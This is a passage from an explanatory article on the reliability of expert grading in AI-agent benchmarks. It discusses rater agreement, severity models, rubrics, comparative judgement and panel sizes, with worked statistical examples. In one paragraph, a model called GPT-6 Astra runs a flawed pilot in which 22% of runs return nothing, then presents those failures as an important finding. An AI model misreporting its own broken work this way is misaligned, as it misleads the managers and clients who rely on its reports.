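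| Panel of three | Panel reliability | Correlation with the quality all schools recognise |
|---|---|---|
| One rater from each of three schools | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Three raters from one school | 0.86 | 0.65 |

In the mixed panel, the schools' tastes partly cancel out, and the reliability is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.60. In the like-minded panel, the shared taste is counted as a real difference between deliverables, so the reliability rises to 2 / (2 + 1/3), or about 0.86. The like-minded panel appears much more reliable but is worse at identifying work that everyone would consider good.

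Separate scores for each school are worth reporting if raters agree more within schools than between them, and if the result depends on which school does the grading. Comparing agreement within and between schools requires at least two raters per school. A's average score on boundaries was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. Their combined average of about 3 matches neither view, and an organisation choosing a chatbot for a crisis line would want to know both scores. If schools differ only in how harshly they grade, a combined score is enough to rank agents that the same raters have graded.

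Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start grading. This seems better than interviewing them afterwards, when they could adjust their stated outlook to fit the grades they have already given.

### Severity, halo and other habits

Raters can differ consistently for reasons other than their philosophy. Some are more severe than others, and some let their general impression of a deliverable influence every separate score, which is called a halo effect. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90 and C's at 0.05, even though both read the same replies.

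Raters who avoid the ends of the scale show central tendency, which makes good and bad work look more alike than they are. Kaufman and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking raters to place similar numbers of poems at each level. Raters' standards may also drift as they grade. For example, a rater who has seen thirty corrupt files may be too generous to one that opens. Benchmark designers can check for drift by slipping in deliverables that the rater has already graded. Comparing every deliverable with a professional's version, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, should also help keep standards steady.

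Statistics alone don't always show whether a pattern in a grader's scores reflects a bad habit or a considered judgement. C had a clear reason for giving a long run of 2s, and was surprised that so few replies included the reminder, but from the scores alone C seemed to have stopped reading.

Severity is the easiest of these effects to correct. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests. For a pass-or-fail grade,

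log(P / (1 − P)) = q − s

P is the probability that the rater passes the deliverable, q is the deliverable's quality, and s is the rater's severity. A scale with more than two grades needs one such equation for each step up, with an extra term for how hard that step is. Researchers can add terms for other influences, or facets, such as task difficulty.

Suppose raters A and B grade the same 100 floor plans. A passes 24 plans that B fails, and B passes 6 that A fails. According to the model, the ratio between the chances of these two outcomes is

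e^(q − sA) / e^(q − sB) = e^(sB − sA)

The quality of the plan cancels out, so we can compare the raters without knowing how good the plans are. The observed ratio is 24/6 = 4, which makes B more severe by log 4, or about 1.4. If A has a 50% chance of passing a plan, B has a 20% chance.

Now suppose B and C grade a different batch, in which B passes 10 plans that C fails and C passes 5 that B fails. C's odds of passing a plan are half of B's and therefore an eighth of A's. A plan that has a 50% chance of passing with A has an 11% chance with C, even though A and C have never graded the same plan. With enough overlaps, a benchmark can put all its raters on one scale and adjust for their severity. It can't do this across groups that have no overlap, such as experts in architecture and experts in music.

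The Rasch model requires fewer ratings than judge response theory because it assumes that all raters are equally discerning. It also gives each rater a single severity, which would not suit the psychiatrists, because A's average exceeded C's by 1.69 points on boundaries and 1.24 on empathy, but by 0.41 to 0.73 on the other qualities. A researcher could estimate a separate severity for each rater on each quality, but no adjustment could recover differences among 332 replies that C graded the same. Raising C's grades to match A's would also make them less accurate if C is right that an AI must always identify itself.

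### What training can change

There is little experimental evidence on training raters of open-ended work. Kaufman and Baer describe a 2005 study in which Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran trained five people with a background in psychology to judge drawings. The trainees looked at drawings from another study and experts' ratings of them, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity.

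These correlations are higher than most quasi-experts achieve, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so the trainees might have done nearly as well without the training. In an earlier study by Amabile, a mixed group of non-experts with no such training rated children's drawings, and their ratings correlated with experts' at 0.69. Differences in the drawings and raters could explain the gap between the two studies' results.

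This kind of training also requires experts to grade a set of examples first, and Kaufman and Baer doubt that it carries over to other types of work. Someone who has learned to judge haiku might also be able to judge sonnets, but probably not stories. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark as varied as the Remote Labor Index.

The evidence on whether training helps grant reviewers was mixed. Nobody measured the psychiatrists' agreement before their 90-minute session, so we can't tell whether it helped. Agreement may have been even worse without it.

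Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because one expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy. This seems too pessimistic about boundaries, since A could easily follow C's rule and give high grades only to replies with an explicit reminder, even without agreeing with the rule. Training can get raters to apply a common standard even if they would have chosen different ones. The benchmark's designers then have to choose that standard, and high agreement among raters will not show whether they chose well.

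Mazeika and colleagues made some choices of this sort for individual projects. Fewer than 20 of the 240 projects have notes for raters. In some of these, the professional's version has features that the brief doesn't mention, and the notes tell raters to ignore those features. Without the notes, one rater might penalise the agent for a missing feature while another did not. Their disagreement would be about the benchmark's rules rather than the quality of the agent's work.

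### Biases that all raters share

Measures of agreement can't reveal a bias that all raters share. Suppose an agent's reports are exactly as good as a professional's, but neat formatting leads experts to prefer them 60% of the time. Two experts choosing independently would then agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% without the bias. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. With GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, the standard error would be only about one to three percentage points, but the agent's score would still be ten points too high.

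Presentation mattered to GDPval's experts. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations by topic and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors, but Claude Opus 4.1, which did best on appearance, had the highest score. The explanations include only the errors that the experts noticed, so a mistake hidden by a good layout would not count against either model.

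Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, convert each page to an image and look for layout problems. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct. Experts are right to prefer a document without black squares, as any client would, but their grading is biased if a spreadsheet's good looks make them less likely to check the sums.

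Length could have a similar effect, because a long report looks thorough and takes more effort to check. But raters don't always reward length. GPT-5's prompt included a warning against excess verbosity, and the graders in the shadow evaluations complained about dense, heavily hedged writing, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite their papers more accessibly. This suggests that the prose could have been a serious distraction from the research.

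A recognisable AI style can also bias grades, because raters who identify the machine's work may let their opinion of AI affect the grade, in either direction. Hiding the source prevents this only if the style doesn't reveal it, and Patwardhan and colleagues admit that it may have done so on GDPval. Removing telltale em dashes would probably do no harm, but putting every report into the same template would also remove differences in layout, which are part of what experts are supposed to judge.

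Labels can influence a whole group of raters without reducing their agreement, as the artists' ages did in Hennessey's experiment with collages. Hiding who made the work protects against this, but raters can still be swayed by good formatting.

One drawback of blinding is that raters who don't know an AI was involved might not check for typical AI faults, such as an ordinary image where the client needed scalable vector graphics. Raters on the Remote Labor Index learn to look for these faults. But raters who search only the agent's version for faults will tend to find more there. Asking blinded raters to run the same checks on both versions would avoid most of this problem.

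To test whether blinding worked, researchers can ask raters after each verdict which version they think is the AI's. Correct guesses don't prove bias, since raters may assume that the worse version came from the AI. Hennessey's design would test for bias more directly by showing one group of experts the true labels, a second group swapped labels and a third group no labels. Because all three groups would grade the same files, any large difference between their verdicts would have to come from the labels.

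## Which grading format makes experts agree?

Benchmark designers can ask graders to score a deliverable against a rubric, give one verdict on the whole, or choose between two deliverables. Experts tend to agree on rubric items whose answers they can look up, and agree less on items that call for judgement. Choosing between two deliverables takes less time and may bring out finer differences in quality, but it can't show whether either one is good enough to use.

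### One memo graded three ways

*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample legal task for AI models. A client has inherited the estate of a musician who released three albums. A contract calls the albums works made for hire, which under US law would make whoever commissioned them the first owner of the copyright. The model has to write a memo about who owned the copyright.

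A rater using a rubric marks 22 statements about the memo as true or false, and the score is the share marked true. One statement is that the memo has no more than 1,500 words. Another is that it concludes the albums were not works made for hire, and the next is that it concludes the copyright therefore belonged first to the musician. A rater giving an overall judgement, as on the Remote Labor Index, would decide whether a client would accept the memo. A rater making a choice, as on GDPval, would read two memos and pick the better one.

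Suppose memo A reaches the right conclusion but runs to 1,700 words. Memo B is short and clear but treats the albums as works made for hire, so it misses two of the statements. If the memos meet all the others, A scores 95% and B scores 91%. A lawyer giving an overall judgement would reject B, because its mistake might lead the client to give up a claim to the albums. A lawyer choosing between the two should also pick A, unless they don't check the law and prefer B's clearer writing.

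Two lawyers could disagree in any of these formats, though about different things. With the rubric, they might disagree about whether A "states" a rule that it only implies. When judging a memo overall, they might disagree about whether it is acceptable to go 200 words over the limit.

### Agreeing that a criterion is met

In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed educational research on rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more consistent, especially when the criteria are specific to the task and raters get training or graded examples. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes scores valid.

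How much a rubric helps depends on the criterion. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, found higher agreement on well-defined skills, such as converting a vector from one form to another, than on criteria that required interpretation or a long chain of steps. The study mainly compared instructors with an AI grader, but it reports that human raters also had more trouble with the interpretive criteria.

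Even a criterion that raters agree on for one task may produce disagreement on another. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' answers to four economics tasks. Krippendorff's alpha exceeded 0.8 for only one criterion, and only on two tasks, while for several other criteria it was well below 0.5. Agreement on whether an answer had a proper conclusion was extremely low on one task but unremarkable on the other three.

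The same raters agreed more about total scores, with agreement reaching the 0.8 range on two tasks. Disagreements about separate criteria can cancel out in a total. For example, two lawyers might both give a memo 20 out of 22 when one thinks it leaves out a rule and the other thinks it leaves out a step in the argument. Such disagreements don't matter much for comparing agents, but they do matter to a developer who wants to use the rubric to find out what to fix.

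Some disagreements come from gaps in a rubric's wording. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a test in which two people applied the same rubrics to images of three objects. Agreement was 0.92 for pallanguzhi, a South Indian board game, 0.88 for a braille notetaker and 0.64 for a guide cane. One rater had not worked with the communities that informed the rubrics, and read one criterion as forbidding any embellishment. A rater who had heard the communities explain what they wanted would have read it less strictly.

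Rubric designers can fix such gaps by rewriting the criteria, but clearer wording may only get raters to agree on the wrong reading. In a trial reported in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarified rubrics made AI judges agree with each other more on some of the material but brought them no closer to human ratings. Human experts might respond differently, since they can ask what a criterion is for.

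### Agreeing on what belongs in the rubric

Even if raters agree on every mark when they grade with someone else's list of criteria, that doesn't show that other experts would have written the same list.

One way to check a finished rubric is to show it to a second expert. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, did this and reports that the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. This is reassuring about the criteria in the rubric, but the test is easy to pass. Most lawyers will agree that the memo should identify the first owner of the copyright. They might also think the rubric omits something important, but asking whether they agree with each existing criterion won't reveal that.

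*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used a harder test, in which experts independently wrote rubrics for questions based on business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two experts' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. That difference may understate the disagreement, because two rubrics of equal length can have different contents. The experts then gave scores, and 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

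Those experts still found all the automatically generated rubrics they saw acceptable or mainly acceptable. So experts may readily approve a rubric that would produce a different score than one they'd write themselves. High approval therefore doesn't mean that a score is independent of who wrote the rubric.

Weights add another source of disagreement. Suppose two lawyers agree that memo B meets 20 of the 22 criteria and misses the two about ownership. The first lawyer weights all the criteria equally and gives B 20/22, or 91%. The second gives each ownership criterion a weight of 5 and every other criterion a weight of 1, so B gets 20/30, or 67%. Their scores differ by 24 points even though they agree on whether B meets each criterion.

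In PRBench, experts give each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. They first place the criterion in one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then pick a number. This probably prevents the largest differences between experts' weights. But once a benchmark has fixed its weights, every rater uses the same ones, so measuring agreement between raters can't show whether another expert would have chosen different weights.

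### Agreement figures without a second expert

Some of the agreement figures published for rubric benchmarks compare human experts with AI graders rather than with each other. Fennelly and colleagues report 89% agreement between human experts and a majority vote of three AI graders on the 5,818 criteria of APEX, ranging from 84.3% in law to 94.5% in management consulting. The graded model passed about 60% of the criteria, so chance agreement would be about 52% and kappa about 0.77.

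That is a good result for the AI graders, but two lawyers might agree with each other more than 84.3% of the time, or less. Some of the disagreements may also come from human mistakes, because reviewers did not check these particular grades.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial documents, reports a kappa of 0.76. All the raters were AI models, four of them from different families, and the paper states that its results do not establish consensus among practitioners.

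The 0.76 also partly reflects selection. During construction, Wang and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.75 between two evaluators and revised or removed criteria with low agreement. They also excluded descriptions such as "deep and thorough" that give a grader nothing definite to check. This makes sense if the goal is consistent scoring. But a senior analyst might care a great deal about the depth of an analysis, and graders can't credit it directly if the rubric leaves out everything they disagree about.

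### When a high score is still a failure

The Remote Labor Index doesn't use rubrics because a good rubric score can hide unprofessional work. The research organisation Epoch AI used rubrics to grade six models, giving each one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own work, with a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even the two leading models, which scored 65%, produced nothing that Epoch AI would have accepted without revision.

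Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Under a rubric, such work can still earn points for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing up the results, even though a research manager would have to throw out the main conclusion.

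Defenders of rubrics can reply that the problem is how the points are added up. Hong and colleagues say they could hand a task over to AI at a score of 100%. With that pass mark, every task fails the rubric, which matches the overall verdict. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* mentions a benchmark of tax work with a slightly lower pass mark, 95% of the rubric, which the best model reached in 10.8% of attempts.

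A high threshold may still pass a deliverable that fails on the one thing that matters. For example, a memo that misses only the final conclusion about who owned the copyright gets 21 of 22 points, just over 95%. A high threshold also magnifies small disagreements between raters. Suppose a memo meets all 22 criteria, and each rater mistakenly marks any given criterion as missed 2.5% of the time. Two raters will then agree on about 95% of the individual criteria. The table shows how often they would agree on the final verdict if their mistakes are independent.

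| Rule for passing the memo | Chance that one rater passes it | Chance that two raters give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 57% | 51% |
| At least 21 of the 22 | 90% | 81% |
| Three must-pass criteria | 93% | 86% |

Must-pass items are the best of these rules, at least for this memo. If the three items include both conclusions about ownership, memo B fails whatever else it gets right, and raters have few chances to disagree. The remaining criteria can still contribute to a score. But someone has to decide which items are essential, and those items need to be clear because a single grading mistake on one reverses the verdict.

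Penalties are a weaker remedy. Wang and colleagues subtract up to 5 points for a catastrophic failure. A typical rubric has three such penalties and about 40 ordinary criteria worth 1 to 5 points each. With their intended mix of weights, the ordinary criteria total roughly 70 to 80 points, so a document that meets all of them but has one catastrophic failure could still score about 93%.

Another defence of rubrics is that they fall short because their writers leave out standards that professionals take for granted. Wang and colleagues collected 1,723 real documents from 57 financial occupations and had AI models extract the features that recur in them, such as the risk warnings in brokers' research reports. For 27 specialised occupations, rubrics built from these features covered 99.1% of the standards found in a separate set of documents, while rubrics based only on the task description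 covered 78.0%. For 30 more conventional occupations, the two kinds of rubric covered nearly the same share (90.7% and 89.2%).

This seems a promising way to find missing criteria, but AI models did most of the work and no practitioner checked whether the extracted standards matter. Features that recur in published documents may reflect habit as much as quality.

The same study also shows that a percentage score is hard to use as a standard. Real documents by practitioners scored only 73.7 out of 100 on average, against about 70 for each of the three AI agents. A pass mark of 95 would fail most of the professionals. Their scores were low partly because the rubrics described the occupation in general rather than the particular task. Wang and colleagues had good reason to write them this way, because a rubric based on the professional's own document would make the professional win almost by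 definition.

### Telling raters what to ignore

Researchers can also keep the overall judgement and narrow what it covers. Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with caveats*, tested this with 16 professional graphic designers, who rated the creativity of 60 works by design students. In half of the works, students expressed the meaning of a word through its lettering. In the other half, they placed two images side by side to make an interesting visual connection. For each set, eight designers followed the usual instructions of the consensual assessment technique, and the other eight were also told to rate creativity alone and disregard things like technical execution.

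| Works | Instructions | Reliability of eight designers (alpha) | One designer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | Usual | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Lettering | Disregard execution | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Paired images | Usual | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Paired images | Disregard execution | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The designers agreed more when they disregarded execution, but the gain is slight, as Jeffries acknowledges, and with eight designers per group it could be luck. The choice of works may have made more difference than the wording of the instructions. In pilot studies, reliability was 0.69 for lettering and 0.56 for T-shirt designs. Jeffries thought those works might have been too similar in quality, so for the main experiment he used the students' grades to select five works at each of six levels. Some of the improvement over the pilots probably comes from the works being easier to tell apart.

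We can check whether the instruction made the ratings less valid by seeing whether it changed which works were rated highest. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.82 for lettering and 0.62 for images, or about 1 and 0.80 after correcting for noise in the ratings. So the instruction seems not to have reduced validity for lettering, where both groups were rating the same quality. For images, roughly a third of the variation in one group's ratings that wasn't noise was unrelated to the other group's ratings.

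Whether that counts as a loss depends on what the ratings are for. Jeffries wanted to measure creativity, and argues that telling the designers to disregard execution helped. Every student had made one work of each type, and students' scores on the two works correlated at 0.43 with this instruction and 0.11 with the usual ones. We would expect a higher correlation if the instruction isolates a general talent, but with 30 students the difference could also be chance.

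If graders of an agent's work were told to ignore execution, they would leave out something that clients pay for. A client who orders a logo needs clean artwork as well as a clever idea, and raters who ignored execution might have passed the engagement ring with crudely rounded prongs. Jeffries did not ask whether a client could use the works, so the experiment can't show how much this omission would matter. Benchmark designers who narrow the question to get more agreement should check that it is still the question they want answered.

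### Choosing between two deliverables

The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing two things than at assigning a value to one of them. In his account, a person's impression of the same thing varies a little from one occasion to the next. If two memos are almost equally good, this variation will often make the weaker one look better, and raters will disagree. The larger the real difference compared with this variation, the more often raters will pick the better memo. A rater's severity applies equally to both memos, so it doesn't affect which one they pick, as is also the case on GDPval.

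Educational researchers developed this idea into comparative judgement, in which raters make many such choices and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. Rubrics and comparative judgement can both produce high agreement, so comparing the two methods directly requires some outside standard of quality.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, created such a standard for legal work. They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey and told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers graded the answers, using a rubric for one task and choices for the next. Legal experts had written the rubrics specifically for these tasks.

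The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favoured it in only 54.2% of cases, counting ties as half, when chance alone would give 50%. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. Time limits the use of rubrics in practice. *Exposía* (2026) reports that instructors on a university writing course did not score students' final research proposals after the term because doing so criterion by criterion would have taken too long.

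The rubrics may have done badly because they didn't measure how the answers differed. Yang and colleagues had varied the answers' depth and nuance, but when they compared answers of different quality one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. If a criterion covers only whether a memo mentions a rule, a memo that mentions the rule scores the same as one that explains it well. A checklist of contents would therefore miss much of the difference even if the lawyers applied it perfectly. A rubric with criteria for depth might have done better.

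The choices also have a serious weakness. The better answers tended to be longer, and lawyers who spend less than two minutes on a pair of legal documents may prefer the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. Without that part, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%.

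Part of the length effect may reflect quality, because a memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer. But the study can't separate the lawyers' preference for fuller coverage of exceptions from a preference for length itself. The speed and accuracy of comparative judgement are less impressive if the lawyers were choosing memos by length.

The lawyers also disagreed with each other fairly often. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices for the same task and quality levels 66.2% of the time. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, any two would agree only about 56% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which lowers agreement. By contrast, GDPval's experts, who agreed 70.8% of the time, compared identical files and spent over an hour on them.

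Pooling the choices helps a great deal. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 choices per task. If each choice is right two times in three, a majority of 17 will be right more than nine times in ten. The pooled choices put the three levels in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the pooled rubric scores. Comparative judgement collects many quick, unreliable choices, so its advantage comes less from making two experts agree than from making it practical to ask more experts.

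### From choices to a scale

The usual model for turning choices into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each deliverable a value θ, and the probability that raters choose A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

Equivalently, the difference θA − θB is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. The Rasch model for rater severity uses the same formula, with a rater in place of the second deliverable.

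Suppose raters choose memo A over memo B in 12 of 16 comparisons, and memo B over memo C in 8 of 12. The odds are 3 to 1 for A against B and 2 to 1 for B against C. If we set C's value at 0, B's is log 2, or 0.69, and A's is 0.69 + log 3, or 1.79. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A, so A should win 86% of the time. When raters have compared every pair, the results are rarely this consistent, and software finds the values that best fit all of them.

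The values are still uncertain after 28 choices. The gap between A and C has a standard error of about 0.84, so its 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 3.44. That interval corresponds to a 54% to 97% chance that A beats C.

To summarise how dependable the whole scale is, researchers use scale separation reliability:

SSR = (variance of the estimated values − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated values

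If the estimated values of a set of memos have a variance of 2.0 and the average squared standard error is 0.5, the SSR is (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75, so about three quarters of the spread reflects real differences between the memos. Like a panel's reliability, SSR rises with the number of judgements, so a high SSR doesn't mean that any two raters would make the same choice. It also rises when the works differ more in quality.

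San Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 comparative judgement assessments in 2019 and found that reaching an SSR of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. For work as varied as the Remote Labor Index, this would take a lot of raters' time, because they can sensibly compare only deliverables for the same brief. If five agents each attempted a project and each deliverable needed 12 comparisons, raters would have to make 30 comparisons, since each one covers two deliverables. At the index's average of 17.4 minutes per comparison, that is almost nine hours per project. Three accept-or-reject verdicts on each of the five deliverables would take less than three hours. Far fewer comparisons per deliverable could be enough if a benchmark reports only each agent's average over all 240 projects.

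Adaptive pairing is meant to save time. Software estimates each work's quality as experts make their choices, then pairs works that seem about equally good. These pairs are the most informative, because the result of comparing an excellent memo with a terrible one is easy to predict.

But in 2015 the assessment researcher Tom Bramley warned that adaptive pairing inflates SSR. If all the memos were equally good and raters chose by tossing a coin, some memos would still win most of their early comparisons by luck. The software would then pair them with other lucky memos, which would also have high values. A memo that wins 12 of 16 comparisons against opponents with an average value of 0 gets a value of log 3, or 1.10. If the software has assigned all its opponents a value of 1, the same 12 wins give it a value of 2.10. Unlucky memos lose to opponents with low values, so their own values drop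 further.

The estimates therefore spread out even though the memos are identical. The standard errors don't grow enough to compensate, so the formula counts much of the extra spread as real differences in quality. A better check is to have two separate groups of raters each produce a scale, then correlate the two. If the raters were tossing coins, a memo that was lucky with one group would be no more likely than any other to be lucky with the second, so the correlation would be around zero.

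### Why the best memo may not be good enough

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between values. If we add 5 to the value of every memo, all the probabilities stay the same. The scale would look the same whether A, B and C were all excellent or all told the client that the albums were works made for hire. More comparisons and more agreement don't help distinguish these cases, because no rater has said whether any memo is acceptable.

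AI models can lead a ranking and still fall short of a fixed standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. The six included the two that top Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, but none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

One solution is to place a deliverable of known quality on the scale. Suppose senior lawyers judge memo L barely acceptable, and comparisons give it a value of 1.5, which becomes the threshold for acceptability. Memo A, at 1.79, is slightly above the threshold and should beat L 57% of the time, but its standard error is 0.84, so it could easily belong below. The senior lawyers may well disagree about whether L is acceptable, but they have to settle that question for only a few memos, and the raters never have to answer it.

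GDPval compares agents' work with a professional's, which also gives the ranking an external reference point. But a client might not accept the professional's work. In METR's study, software maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had already merged. An agent that wins half of its comparisons has matched the professionals, but it may also produce work that a client would reject.

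Benchmark designers can also combine the formats. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform choices between deliverables rather than to produce scores. For the copyright memo, raters could first check two or three must-pass items, such as the conclusion about ownership, and then choose between the memos that pass. Memo B would fail this check, so a lawyer who likes its clear writing couldn't choose it.

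## How many raters and how many tasks are needed?

One expert's grade is fairly unreliable in any format, so benchmark designers have to collect many grades, either by having more experts grade each deliverable or by adding tasks. A dependable verdict on a single deliverable requires several experts, often six or more. For an agent's average score, adding tasks with one expert grading each usually improves reliability more than adding experts, unless the tasks are expensive to produce.

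### Grading one deliverable

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average grade from the reliability of one rater, r. Solving it for the number of raters gives the panel size needed for a target reliability, R:

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

GDPval's raters had a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.40. When nearly all verdicts are wins or losses, that figure is close to an ICC, so we can use it as r. For a target reliability of 0.80, the formula gives (0.80 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.20) = 6 raters. If r is 0.30, which is typical of peer review, the result is 9.3, so the panel needs ten raters.

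| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three raters' average | Raters needed for 0.70 | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use three raters per deliverable, which gives a reliability of 0.67 if r is 0.40. If quality and rating errors both follow bell curves, two separate panels of three grading the same deliverables would put a random pair in the same order 73% of the time. Two panels of six would agree on the order 80% of the time, and two panels of fourteen 86%.

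Larger panels soon require a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a particular task. At that rate, six experts would need almost 11 hours in total, longer than the professional takes to do the task.

The reliability of a majority vote depends instead on the share of all qualified experts who would pass the deliverable. If 90% would, a panel of three will wrongly fail it only 3% of the time. If 60% would, the error rate is 35% for a panel of three, 27% for nine and 17% for twenty-one. No affordable panel can settle borderline cases, so a benchmark might do better to report them as borderline.

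A majority vote of three also doesn't always need three raters, because the third can't change the result if the first two agree. If the first two raters disagree on 30% of deliverables, calling in the third only for those takes an average of 2.3 ratings per deliverable and gives the same verdicts. The researchers would then have to calculate agreement from the first two votes alone, since the third rater sees only disputed work.

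### Sources of error in an agent's score

Most readers of a benchmark want to know how good an agent is on average, not whether one floor plan deserved to pass. Rater error is only part of the uncertainty in that average. Even with perfect raters, the agent might have scored higher or lower on a different set of tasks.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, handles both kinds of error together. It splits the variance in grades into parts, as the ICC does, but with more than one source of error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the theory to models, test items and raters. For agents' work, the parts are:

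| Source of variance | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | One agent does better work on the whole |
| Task | Every agent gets low grades for animation |
| Rater | One rater is harsher than the others |
| Agent and task | One agent is unusually good at spreadsheets |
| Agent and rater | A rater likes one agent's writing style |
| Task and rater | A rater is strict about floor plans but lenient about logos |
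| All three, plus noise | A rater overlooks a mistake in one agent's floor plan |

A researcher first runs a generalizability study, or G-study, which estimates the size of each part of the variation in a set of grades. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates to predict the error of untried designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a 2001 text by Brennan for the classical use of D-studies, which is to choose how many raters, items and occasions to include. The paper recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in the real evaluation.

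If every rater grades every agent on every task, the design is crossed. The variance of the error when comparing agents is then

agent-task variance / tasks + agent-rater variance / raters + residual variance / (tasks × raters)

Variance due to tasks alone or raters alone doesn't affect comparisons between agents, because a hard task or a harsh rater affects every agent equally. Benchmarks that cover many professions can't use a crossed design, so their raters are nested within tasks or occupations. Nesting is cheaper, but it makes some sources of variance impossible to separate. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, for example, used different raters on each occasion, so its analysis could not isolate how particular raters responded to particular students.

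The G-study *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* shows how the estimates guide a design. Each of its 299 students in clinical training had three raters, who each graded the student on two occasions. Differences between students made up 23% of the variance, raters 59% and occasions 18%. Because a rater asked again mostly repeats the same opinion, six ratings from one rater would have a reliability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.65 for one rating from each of six raters.

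### More tasks or more raters

Suppose each task has its own raters, who grade nothing else, and they score a deliverable 1 if it beats the professional's and 0 if it doesn't. Let the agent-task variance be 0.10 and the residual variance, which now includes everything to do with raters, be 0.15. These values are illustrative, not estimates from a benchmark, though they would fit an agent that wins about half the time and raters with a reliability of 0.40. The standard error of the agent's average score is

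√(0.10 / tasks + 0.15 / (tasks × raters per task))

| Design | Ratings | Standard error | 95% interval, in percentage points | Gap needed to separate two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, one rater each | 220 | 0.034 | ±6.6 | 9.3 points |
| 220 tasks, three raters each | 660 | 0.026 | ±5.1 | 7.2 points |
| 660 tasks, one rater each | 660 | 0.019 | ±3.8 | 5.4 points |

The last two designs use the same number of ratings, but the one with more tasks has about a quarter less error, because tripling the tasks reduces both parts of the error and tripling the raters reduces only the residual part. Even an unlimited number of raters on 220 tasks would leave a standard error of 0.021, which is higher than the standard error with one rater on each of 660 tasks.

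If tasks are free and plentiful, one rater per task is best. When the total number of ratings is fixed at B and each task gets K of them, the error variance is (0.10K + 0.15) / B, which is smallest when K is 1. The same is true for any other values of the two variances, which are 0.10 and 0.15 here.

A benchmark can therefore be reliable even if its individual grades are not. Suppose the agents' true win rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points and a single grade has a reliability of 0.40. With one rater on each of 220 tasks, 90% of the variance in the agents' scores would reflect real differences between them. If the standard deviation were three points, that share would drop to 44%, and increasing the number of tasks to 660 would raise it to 70%. Leading agents are often this close together, so ranking them takes far more data than separating good agents from bad ones.

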